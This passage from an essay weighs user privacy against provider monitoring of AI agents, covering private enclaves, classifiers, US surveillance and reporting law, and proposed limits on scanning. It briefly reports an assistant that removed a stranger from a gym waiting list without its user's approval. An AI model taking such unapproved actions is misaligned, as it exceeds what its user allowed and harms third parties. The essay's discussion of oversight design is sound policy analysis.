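People who fear unseen misuse base their argument first on the guests, who never agreed to the secrecy that protects the fraudster. This argument is much stronger when there could be thousands of victims. De Mello Barreto singles out biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure as the misuse that could best justify compulsory monitoring. The provider also cannot warn others about such an attempt without seeing it.

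This side of the argument is stronger when an agent misbehaves, because its user may not know that anything is wrong. The Australian whose assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list had not approved that step. One user might put this down to bad luck, but a provider that saw the same behaviour in a thousand accounts would know that its model had a fault and could correct it. The provider would not need anyone's name, and an accurate count from inside the enclaves might be enough.

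Those on the other side fear an agent like the one Matthew Green describes, which searches a person's whole digital life and reports what it finds to the government. Gloria Z shares the concern and ranks mass surveillance in the name of AI safety among the worst outcomes. A classifier attached to an agent is more intrusive than one attached to a search box, because the agent's context includes things written in confidence by other people, such as Mike, who did not choose the agent, its provider or its monitoring rules.

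This fear has some basis in American law. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to users' communications but makes exceptions for consent, ordinary business and the protection of the company's own property. Companies may tell the authorities about an immediate danger of death or serious injury, but they have no clear duty to do so. Providers therefore decide for themselves how much to monitor and when to call the police, which is partly why OpenAI's 200 referrals are hard to judge.

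A law requiring companies to report what they find could discourage them from looking. Online services in the United States must report child sexual abuse material that they detect, but they don't have to search for it. Appeals courts have accepted this arrangement, and one explained that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". De Mello Barreto warns that under a similar rule for AI, some companies might choose not to look, or might adopt designs that prevent them from looking. A company could then present a private enclave as a benefit to users while also avoiding an expensive duty.

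Compulsory record-keeping would avoid that problem but raise a constitutional one. The Supreme Court upheld a record-keeping requirement for banks in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records. In 2018 it gave phone location data stronger protection. Lower courts applying that decision consider how revealing and comprehensive the data is, and whether its collection is inescapable and automatic. In 2025, De Mello Barreto thought automatic collection was the weakest argument for protecting AI conversations, because people typed their questions deliberately. The argument is considerably stronger for an always-on agent that reads messages as they arrive.

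To limit monitoring, de Mello Barreto suggests automated scanning for specific signs of catastrophic misuse, fixed deletion dates, a ban on using the data for other purposes, and a right for users to sue over improper access. This is close to the signed monitoring plan, except that courts would enforce the limits instead of an enclave. The two approaches could be combined. An enclave can show that nobody has secretly changed the list of forbidden subjects, but it cannot prevent a parliament from passing a law that adds to the list.

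How much oversight the provider keeps should depend on what the model can do. For an agent that books restaurants, blocking inside the enclave and releasing well-protected counts would let the provider keep fixing its model, but some petty fraudsters could try again. That seems a reasonable trade for such an agent, but it is much harder to accept for a model that can break into well-protected systems. The provider may get only one chance to stop an attack, and knowing only that some user triggered an alert would not be enough.

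Gloria Z argues against banning private AI services altogether. A ban would expose many honest people's messages to providers, and it would not affect anyone who had already downloaded an open-weight model.
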